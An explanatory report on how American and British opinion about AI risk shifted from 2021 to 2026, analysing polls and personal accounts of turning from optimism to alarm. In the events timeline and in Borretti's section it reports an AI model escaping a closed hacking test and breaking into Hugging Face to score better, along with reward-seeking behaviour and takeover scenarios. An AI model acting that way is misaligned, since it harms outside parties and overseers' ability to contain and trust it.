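# How people move from optimism about technology to concern about AI risk, and what persuades them

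## What does it mean to change one's mind about AI risk?

Opinions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) range from indifference to the belief that it could end humanity, and people's views shift in both directions. Some who expected AI mainly to do good now want companies to slow down, while others have heard the same warnings and stayed calm or grown less worried over time. Researchers study these changes through opinion polls, experiments and surveys of AI specialists, and some people have published accounts of changing their minds.

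People worry about AI in two ways that are easy to confuse. General concern is unease about AI's effect on daily life, jobs or society, which pollsters often measure by asking whether people feel more concerned or more excited. Extinction concern is worry that AI could end humanity or permanently take control from it. A translator who has lost half her clients to software may feel strong general concern but no extinction concern. Pollsters ask about the two separately, and a rise in one is not evidence of a rise in the other.

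### Where people start

Techno-optimism is the expectation that faster technological progress, including in AI, will on balance make life much better. Philosophers disagree about how much a techno-optimist has to believe. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines it as the view that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to, and that technology is a large part of the reason. By this definition, expecting improvement is not enough. Danaher imagines a future identical to the present except that each person gets an extra ice cream every week. That future would be better than today, but it wouldn't justify optimism if the world was bad to begin with. In a reply, Königs rejects this definition in favour of a simpler one, that a techno-optimist believes technology makes the world a better place. The simpler definition suits opinion about AI, since many people think poorly of the present and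 expect AI to improve it.

Danaher also points out that optimists can think a good future is certain, likely, or merely possible with hard work and some luck. The last, weakest form of optimism is compatible with fear. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress a century's worth of progress into a few years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats this forecast as typical of AI chief executives. Amodei has also called for companies and governments to slow the technology down. So a person can become alarmed about AI without giving up techno-optimism.

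Many people who don't worry about extinction from AI are sceptics who think AI is overhyped, rather than optimists. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, describes this position among left-wing American writers, who he says hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls it a "spicy autocomplete machine", a program that guesses the next word. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors compared such programs to a "stochastic parrot", which talks without understanding. Such critics can be very concerned about AI in general, but they have little reason to fear extinction if they think AI only guesses words. Kagan-Kans thinks their view was perhaps defensible in 2023 but is now outdated.

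Enthusiasts therefore have less to change their minds about than sceptics do. An enthusiast already believes that AI will be enormously powerful and only has to doubt that people will keep control of it, while a sceptic must first accept that AI will be that powerful. Kapoor and colleagues make the related observation that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would overcome every social and institutional obstacle.

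A person can also be impressed by AI without being alarmed by it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology and not a separate species with plans of its own. In their later essay with Bommasani, they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Someone who moves from alarm to this view becomes less worried about AI without thinking it any less capable.

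### What can change

A change of mind about AI risk may be a change in any of five things. The first is the probability a person gives to catastrophe. The second is emotional concern, or how frightened or uneasy they feel. The third is policy preference, such as wanting a pause or a regulator. The fourth is salience, or how much the issue occupies their thoughts or affects their vote, as distinct from what they answer when asked about it. The fifth is action, such as writing to a politician, changing jobs or giving money.

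Marta, a hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio, would in January put the chance that AI ends humanity this century at one in a hundred. In July she reads that an AI system has broken into another company's computers, and she raises her estimate to one in ten. She feels no different, sleeps well and keeps using a chatbot for her spreadsheets. When a pollster calls, she agrees that AI companies should slow down but says health insurance will decide her vote. In October her employer hands half the invoices to software. Now she is frightened, talks about AI at dinner and writes to her congressman about jobs, but her estimate of extinction has not changed since July. Her brother also puts the chance at one in ten, but he opposes any slowdown because he thinks China would pull ahead.

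Marta changed her mind in stages. Her probability estimate changed in July, and her feelings, priorities and behaviour changed in October for a different reason. A pollster who asked a single question would have caught only one of these changes.

Polling suggests that people can also support a pause in AI development without believing that AI will lead to catastrophe. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, recruited through the online survey pool Prolific, and adjusted the results to represent the population. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, yet more in favour of a pause. Older respondents were also more doubtful about superhuman AI and about extinction, yet the oldest group was the most in favour of a pause.

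A general expectation of harm may explain much of people's worry about AI. Elsey and Moss found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it day to day, and that this link was stronger than the one between worry and a belief in extinction. Perhaps losing a job is easier to picture than extinction. Elsey and Moss also acknowledge that a question about good and harm in general may capture every complaint a person has.

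Insiders, too, can feel differently about AI risk without changing their estimate of it. After an OpenAI system hacked another company in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident "that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported. He was describing an emotion, and the remark doesn't show whether his estimate of the danger had changed.

### Messages and messengers

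Three more terms describe what might change people's minds. Framing means presenting an issue through one aspect of it, such as jobs, children or extinction. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the argument for it. A reader who learns that Amodei wants a slowdown, reads the essay and weighs its reasons has not deferred, even if Amodei's name first drew them to it.

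A backfire effect occurs when people's views move away from a message after they are exposed to it. Backlash is organised or public opposition to a message or its senders, and it can occur without a backfire effect. If a president denounces a warning about AI on television while the people who heard the warning become more worried, there has been a backlash even though the warning worked on its audience.

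### What each kind of evidence can show

Most figures on public opinion come from repeated polls, in which a pollster puts the same question to a new sample of people each time. These polls show only net change. If 40% of the public is concerned in spring and 50% in autumn, 10% of the population may have become concerned while nobody stopped being concerned, or 30% may have become concerned while 20% stopped. More polls of different people would not show which happened.

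A panel survey can track changes in individuals' views because researchers re-interview the same people. But participants drop out, and those who stay may care more about the subject than those who leave. Repeated questions about AI may also lead people to follow the news about it. On an unfamiliar topic, many people have no settled view, so they give one answer in March and another in June without having reconsidered anything. Elsey and Moss worried about such "pseudo-opinions" in their own results. In a panel, these shifts can be mistaken for real changes of mind. A panel also can't identify the cause of a change by itself, since many other things happen between two interviews.

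The best way to study what causes people to change their minds is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to see different messages and then compares their answers. Half the participants might read an article about extinction and the other half an article about gardening. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the article. But participants usually answer within minutes of reading something they would otherwise have skipped, and researchers have to survey them again weeks later to learn whether the effect lasted. The average effect can also be zero even when a message changes people's views, because it may alarm half its readers and reassure the other half equally.

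Before-and-after studies without a control group provide weaker evidence. If the organisers of a debate or film screening survey the audience before and after, and concern has risen, the event may be responsible. But the audience chose to come and knows which answer the organisers hope for. Without a control group, there is no way to separate these influences from the effect of the event itself.

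Of these sources, only personal testimony gives people's reasons in their own words and order. It is good evidence that a route from optimism to alarm exists, but weak evidence of how many people take it, because those who never changed their minds, or who did and later drifted back, seldom write essays about it. People also tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were, and may credit an argument when a respected friend's earlier change of mind was decisive.

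### How the question shapes the answer

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because respondents guess what the researcher wants. Rethink Priorities tried to reduce it when asking about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The polling company YouGov had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and found 58% to 61% support across three wordings. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The mention of disagreement is unlikely to explain it alone, since one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The number of signatories is both an elite cue and a possible hint about the desired answer, and the comparison cannot separate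 the two effects.

Ambiguous wording is another problem. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss noted that "concerned" could mean that a respondent thought the outcome was probable, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about it. So they asked about likelihood and worry separately. By their estimate, 22% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought the same about the next 10 years. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

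These figures do not quite establish that people expected doom without worrying much about it. The 22% could in principle all belong to the 28% who worried a fair amount or more. The worry question also covered AI's negative effects in general, so the two questions differ in subject as well as in kind. Elsey and Moss had no figures for how much people worried about anything else, so it is hard to say whether 72% is unusual. The poll does support the more modest conclusion that, in the spring of 2023, a high figure for "concern" did not show how much AI was on people's minds.

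Respondents may also adjust their answers to look sensible, hiding a fear of extinction so as not to seem unhinged, or claiming one so as not to seem naive. To investigate this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many others thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Elsey and Moss could not tell whether some people were hiding their fears or people are just bad at guessing what others think.

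Even whether people seem more hopeful or fearful about AI depends on how the question is asked. Earlier in 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that just 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options between good and harm, so the gap should not be read as a rise in optimism.

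Differences between more recent polls may also reflect their wording and samples rather than a change in opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five polls from 2026. Fox News found 59% saying "too quickly" in January, AP-NORC found 64% saying "too fast" in late September, and The Economist and YouGov found 71% saying "too quickly" in early October. These figures don't establish a steady rise, because Fox News asked about the *use* of AI while the others asked about its development or advance, and AP-NORC sampled all adults while the other two sampled registered voters. Two further polls were taken within two weeks of each other in September. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research, and 55% said stop or slow down. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until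 their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one or the other. That condition gives people a reason to agree, and the 22-point gap between these two polls is larger than the 12-point rise across the first three. To measure change, a pollster has to repeat the same question to the same kind of sample.

### Events from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments", and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one surge of public attention to AI safety in every year since. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public,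 though experts disagreed about how alarming it was (Scientific American, *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to do better on the test. Hugging Face's co-founder found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary, though it did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). President Donald Trump then floated further controls on AI, Semafor reported. In September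 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the warnings exaggerated (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

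## How has public concern about AI moved since 2021?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, and nearly all of the increase came within eight months. The clearest record comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. It has asked US adults six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The results, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), measure general concern about AI, not concern about extinction.

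| Date of poll | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Of the 15-point rise in concern, 14 points came between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Differences that small could be chance, since even the latest poll, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points. A change in Pew's question can't explain the 14-point jump, because the polls before and after it used identical wording. Only the 2021 question opened by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech, according to the question list in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195*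 (2026).

Pew's December 2022 poll took place about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. By the following August, people had also heard about the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. With no poll in between, the series can't show which of these mattered, if any. Between the two polls, the ambivalent group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. These changes could have come from mostly ambivalent people becoming concerned, or from some excited people becoming ambivalent while a larger number of ambivalent people became concerned.

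American local politicians shifted even more sharply over roughly the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected them to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, though Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. Many of these opinions were probably loosely held, since 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

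### Disagreement about the years since 2023

Other pollsters have not found the plateau that Pew found after 2023. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The two pollsters' results are compatible, because someone can think AI has so far done about as much good as harm and still feel more worried than excited about its spread.

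A third pattern appears in four polls that Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, ran between August 2023 and January 2026. Respondents chose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. The share choosing the risks rose in every age group. The share who were unsure fell in most age groups, so some of the rise may have come from people who had been unsure rather than hopeful.

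YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. This was a large increase for six months, and it did not appear in responses to Pew's question. The rise then stopped, and the figure was 46% in YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April.

No pollster that asked about general concern in both 2023 and 2026 has found it clearly lower in 2026. Whether it is higher depends on the question. People's feelings may also have grown stronger without any change in the number who are concerned. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who said they were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Someone who went from worried to angry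 would still give the same answer when asked whether their concern outweighs their excitement.

### Young adults and jobs

Pew's national figure for concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023 because a rise among adults under 30 offset a fall among people aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s more concerned than excited was 31% in 2021, 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026, and their excitement fell from 25% to 11% over the five years. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, almost as much as it rose among under-30s in that time. Coverage of AI opinion has paid more attention to the rise among the young. The other two age groups changed by no more than three points between 2023 and 2026.

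Gallup found the same trend among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise in the final year was the largest of any age group.

These figures don't show how many young people changed their minds. Between 2021 and 2026, about two in five of the people aged 18 to 29 were replaced as older members turned 30 and teenagers turned 18. The newcomers may be unusually pessimistic. In Research!America's January 2026 poll, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Some of the rise among under-30s could therefore come from worried teenagers turning 18.

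Expectations about employment have worsened too. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among under-30s, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found an increase from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026.

Yet workers are no more afraid for their own jobs. In YouGov polls, the share of employed Americans who were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. So the growing pessimism is about jobs in the country as a whole. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry varied much more, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 41% in April 2026.

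### Concern about extinction

YouGov has also asked Americans how worried they are that AI might wipe out humanity. The first figure below is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the late 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | People polled |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
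| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, and then recovered. It was still only 37% in March 2025, so most of the recovery came within about three months. Each of the smaller polls has a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about five and a half points. The fall and the recovery were both larger than that, but the changes from 43% in 2025 to 45% in 2026 and from April 2023 to April 2026 were smaller.

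The wording stayed almost the same throughout, but the 2023 polls covered US adults, while the 2025 and 2026 polls covered adult citizens. In 2026 the question also came near the end of a long survey, after respondents had rated their concern about ten other possible harms, ranging from deepfakes to weapons. Rating those harms first could have made people more worried, or it could have made extinction seem remote by comparison.

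Over the same period, Pew's measure of general concern barely changed. Between mid-2023 and late 2024, many people apparently stopped worrying about extinction without becoming more comfortable with AI in daily life. The two kinds of concern may have diverged again in 2026. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned about extinction, up from 42% in 2023, with almost no change among conservatives.

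Frequent AI users' answers also show why surveys should ask about extinction risk and AI's general effects separately. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But heavy users were less pessimistic about AI's general effects. In summer 2026, 29% of them expected its impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The surveys are three years apart, so users may have changed in the meantime. Still, someone who finds AI useful every day might for that reason be more inclined to believe it could become dangerous.

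It is unclear how seriously to take such answers. The 2023 survey also asked about the likelihood of nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public will call an alien apocalypse "somewhat likely", that answer doesn't show much conviction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. That is slightly below the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later, although the broader category should worry at least as many people. The gap is small enough to be chance.

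### The polls of autumn 2026

Much higher figures appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's 45% in April, but the gap combines any real change with a large and unknown effect of wording. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to survival rather than the end of the human race, and used "could potentially" rather than "will", so even people confident that humanity will survive AI could say they were concerned.

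News coverage can overstate such a result, as it did with a Politico poll earlier in the month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) called this fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called it terror. Seeing a risk is a judgement about probability, which people can make without being frightened.

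Quinnipiac also asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) harming it on their own. Many people who say they are concerned about human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments.

In the 2026 polls collected by Hendrix, support for stopping or slowing AI development ranges from 55% (CBS News and YouGov) to 77% (Quinnipiac). Quinnipiac's question included the added condition about evaluating safety. Both polls offered the same four choices, from stopping to speeding up. With the condition, 30% chose to stop and 14% to keep the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% without it. Chance could account for about four points of the 22-point difference in the totals. The pollsters' methods may account for some of the rest, but the condition is the obvious candidate.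 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reasonably concludes from its poll that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, though stopping was far more popular in Quinnipiac's poll.

Removing choices has a similar effect. A 2025 Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, and pushing ahead quickly at the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% picked the first. This equals Quinnipiac's figure from more than a year later, but the Axios Harris question made the slower option sound careful and the faster one reckless, and it gave people who were content with the current pace no option to pick.

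Even matching poll results can reflect different opinions. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64% saying it was developing "too fast", as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Of those who expressed a view, 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's said the pace was too fast. This doesn't necessarily mean that opinion softened by ten points, because many unsure people may say the pace is about right when pressed.

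Pollsters who had asked a similar question earlier in the year provide better evidence about the effect of the autumn warnings. The Economist and YouGov found 71% saying AI was moving too fast in a poll on 9–11 May (YouGov, 2026), and 71% again in early October. The break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' statement and Amodei's essay all came between those two polls. The October poll included only registered voters, so the comparison isn't perfect. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

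Yet YouGov's own *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described American concern as rising fast that month. Both descriptions may be accurate. When seven in ten people already say that AI is moving too fast, new warnings can persuade few others of that, but they can still make those who already agree see the danger as more serious.

Britain seems to have moved in the same direction. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry. Longer-term comparisons are difficult because most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run figures are rare even for the United States.

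### How many people changed their minds?

Pew's figures for 2021 and 2026 leave open how many people became concerned. Suppose the population were fixed at 100 people, of whom 37 were concerned at the start and 52 at the end. If *S* people stopped being concerned and *N* people became concerned, then

37 − *S* + *N* = 52, so *N* = *S* + 15.

Only the 37 people who were originally concerned could stop being concerned, so the number who stopped (*S*) is between 0 and 37, and the number who became concerned (*N*) is between 15 and 52. At the lower end, nobody stopped and 15 people became concerned. At the upper end, all 37 stopped and 52 of the other 63 became concerned. An unchanged total is no more informative. The total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, which is compatible with anything from no new concern to 48% of the population becoming concerned while another 48% stopped.

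The upper end of the first range is hard to believe. If people's answers in 2021 did not predict their answers in 2026 at all, 52% of the 63 people who were not concerned in 2021, or about 33 people, would be concerned in 2026. *N* could be higher only if people who were concerned in 2021 were less likely than everyone else to be concerned in 2026. A realistic range is therefore 15 to 33.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next 10 years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. Individuals' answers changed more than the overall share did. The correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds was 0.64, where 1 would mean the spring answers perfectly predicted the summer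 ones and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center does not report how many people switched sides, but the correlation between answers in the two rounds allows a rough estimate. If those answers followed a joint bell curve, about one in seven people with an opinion would have moved into the "negative" group within four months, and slightly more would have moved out of it. More than a quarter would then have switched, even though the net change was only about two points.

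Some of that movement probably comes from people who had no settled answer, rather than from people changing their minds. But the panel could detect real shifts. Among people interviewed twice, opposition to new data centres in their own areas rose by 12.5 points over the same four months, far more than chance would produce.

If the same correlation held for Pew's figures, about 22 people in 100 would have become more concerned than excited about AI between 2021 and 2026, and about 7 would have stopped being so. This estimate is crude because the correlation was measured over four months, while Pew's figures span nearly five years. People's answers usually change more over a longer period, which would raise both numbers, but careless or borderline answers inflate them. Still, for every two or three Americans who became more concerned than excited, at least one probably moved the other way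 or gave answers that made it look as if they had.

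## What reasons do people give for turning from optimism to alarm?

The best evidence of why people turn from optimism to alarm about AI is a small collection of essays and interviews by people who did. Polls provide little evidence of their reasons. Three writers published such accounts in autumn 2026, and several well-known engineers and scientists had done so years earlier.

### Borretti on jobs, training and control

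The most detailed recent account is *The Education of a Doomer* by Fernando Borretti (2026), a programmer who used to be excited about AI. He takes his old beliefs one at a time and explains why he gave each one up.

Machines have taken over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790, and people today are richer, healthier and better educated. He therefore used to assume there would still be work for him after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If there wasn't, he thought he could live on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. Life without work didn't worry him, since he had recently spent a period of unemployment reading, coding and seeing friends.

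Borretti then began to think about politics. He reasoned that workers have power because they can withdraw their work or disrupt production. Truck drivers can stop deliveries, and factory workers can sabotage the machines. People whom the economy doesn't need can't make such threats, so a government might have little reason to keep paying them. If AI also fought the wars, rulers could be as repressive as they liked. Borretti grants that his old view may still prove right if people and AI continue to need each other. But his new argument doesn't require AI to disobey anyone, so a person could accept it without worrying about extinction.

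The argument assumes that governments look after people mainly because they need their labour. Pensioners are a difficult case for this assumption, because many governments support them even though they do little paid work. Borretti could reply that pensioners have votes and working children, and that both would matter less to a government with an automated army.

Borretti changed his mind about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, for a different reason. He had hoped it would be an ordinary engineering problem that people could solve by experiment. Early chatbots seemed very human, could discuss morality well, and were too weak to do much damage when they failed. Since about 2024, however, companies have relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Borretti thinks this has made models more capable but harder to understand,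 and more likely to pursue reward in ways nobody wanted. He cites their increasingly unreadable prose and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. He claims such incidents are becoming more common but gives no count, and wider use of AI would produce more of them even if each model behaved no worse.

His third old belief, which he had hardly noticed holding, was that people would *want* to stay in control. He now expects them to give control away. In the weaker version of this idea, competition pushes them to do so, because companies and countries that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that don't. In the stronger version, AI becomes so knowledgeable and pleasant that people hand over power willingly, correctly believing that it will do a better job.

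A series of observations, rather than a single event, persuaded him of the stronger version. He kept coming across AI-written text, including a paper that argued against using AI in mathematics and a whole book about life after AGI. Programmers stopped talking about compilers and logic and started talking about prompts. People he met treated ChatGPT as an oracle. These observations are good evidence that people rely on AI for work they used to do themselves, but weaker evidence about political power, because someone who lets a chatbot write an essay may still object to one running the police.

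### Fukuyama on delegation

Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who wrote *The End of History and the Last Man*, also came to worry about AI, though he was more sceptical at first. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Francis Fukuyama*, an unsigned online reference page, he called the idea of existential risk from AI "absurd" in 2023. By June 2025 he was writing that he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers that this technology poses", and he said he had changed his mind because he had learned more about where AI might be heading.

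In the podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines. This is close to Borretti's third fear, and it fits Fukuyama's career studying how institutions distribute power.

Fukuyama became alarmed about AI but still thinks its makers exaggerate. *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (Fukuyama, 2025) mocks Silicon Valley's worship of very clever people and argues that AI can't build a new society by itself. He published *Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk* in September 2026, and he still rejects extreme forecasts of economic growth. A person can consistently hold both views because explosive growth would require factories, laws and habits to change quickly, whereas people can delegate a decision to a machine in an afternoon.

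### Bregman on who was right

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is an optimist by reputation. Prospect magazine interviewed him during Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and concluded that he found it hard to stay gloomy for long. But his optimism was about people and social progress, and he had a low opinion of AI. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he nodded along when critics called AI a con, and laughed in 2024 when ChatGPT couldn't count the letter r in "strawberry". He says he also met young researchers working on the danger of rogue AI and thought they were wasting their talent.

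AI then kept learning to do things the critics had ruled out. It learned to count the r's, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Bregman went back to see what else the critics had predicted. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong.

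Bregman next looked at the people he had considered crazy. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at a small research non-profit, predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman reports that the world is now five months ahead of that scenario's schedule. He also cites an investigation by the research group METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

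So Bregman became alarmed after learning that some forecasters had been right, which led him to trust them. Their record may or may not justify that trust, but the predictions that came true were about AI's capabilities, and the deadly ending of *AI 2027* is a further claim about what AI would choose to do.

Foster (2026) reports in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* that Bregman, in a video version of the essay, also asks people to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others about the subject. Foster finds this ludicrous and argues that anyone who truly expected armageddon would surely do more than call their representatives.

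### Earlier changes of mind

One of Borretti's essays on politics, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, has nearly the same title as Bill Joy's famous article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had spent his career building faster computers and thought of conscious robots as science fiction. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him such robots were coming soon, and he read a draft of Kurzweil's new book.

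The book was optimistic, but it quoted a disturbing passage that turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski described two futures. In one, people gradually become so dependent on machines that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski, who had badly injured a friend of his, but couldn't dismiss the reasoning. Borretti's arguments about control and jobs closely resemble those two futures.

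Joy had also expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010. New work in molecular electronics persuaded him that progress could continue until about 2030, which would make computers roughly a million times as powerful. He realised that his own work might help to build humanity's replacement. He concluded that scientists should give up some research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

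Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, but in the 1990s he belonged to a circle of techno-optimists called the Extropians. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention about the history of the AI risk movement, describes how he went from wanting to speed up superintelligence to believing that nobody could control it safely. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to help build it. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so the sooner it existed, the better.

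In essays published in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he abandoned this assumption. He started to plan for the possibility that he was wrong, at first as a precaution. As he planned more carefully, he found less reason to think that a mind's goals would improve with its intelligence. A superintelligence built on his original plan might have pursued almost any goal. He seems to have changed his mind almost entirely through reasoning, since no machine had misbehaved and no forecast had failed.

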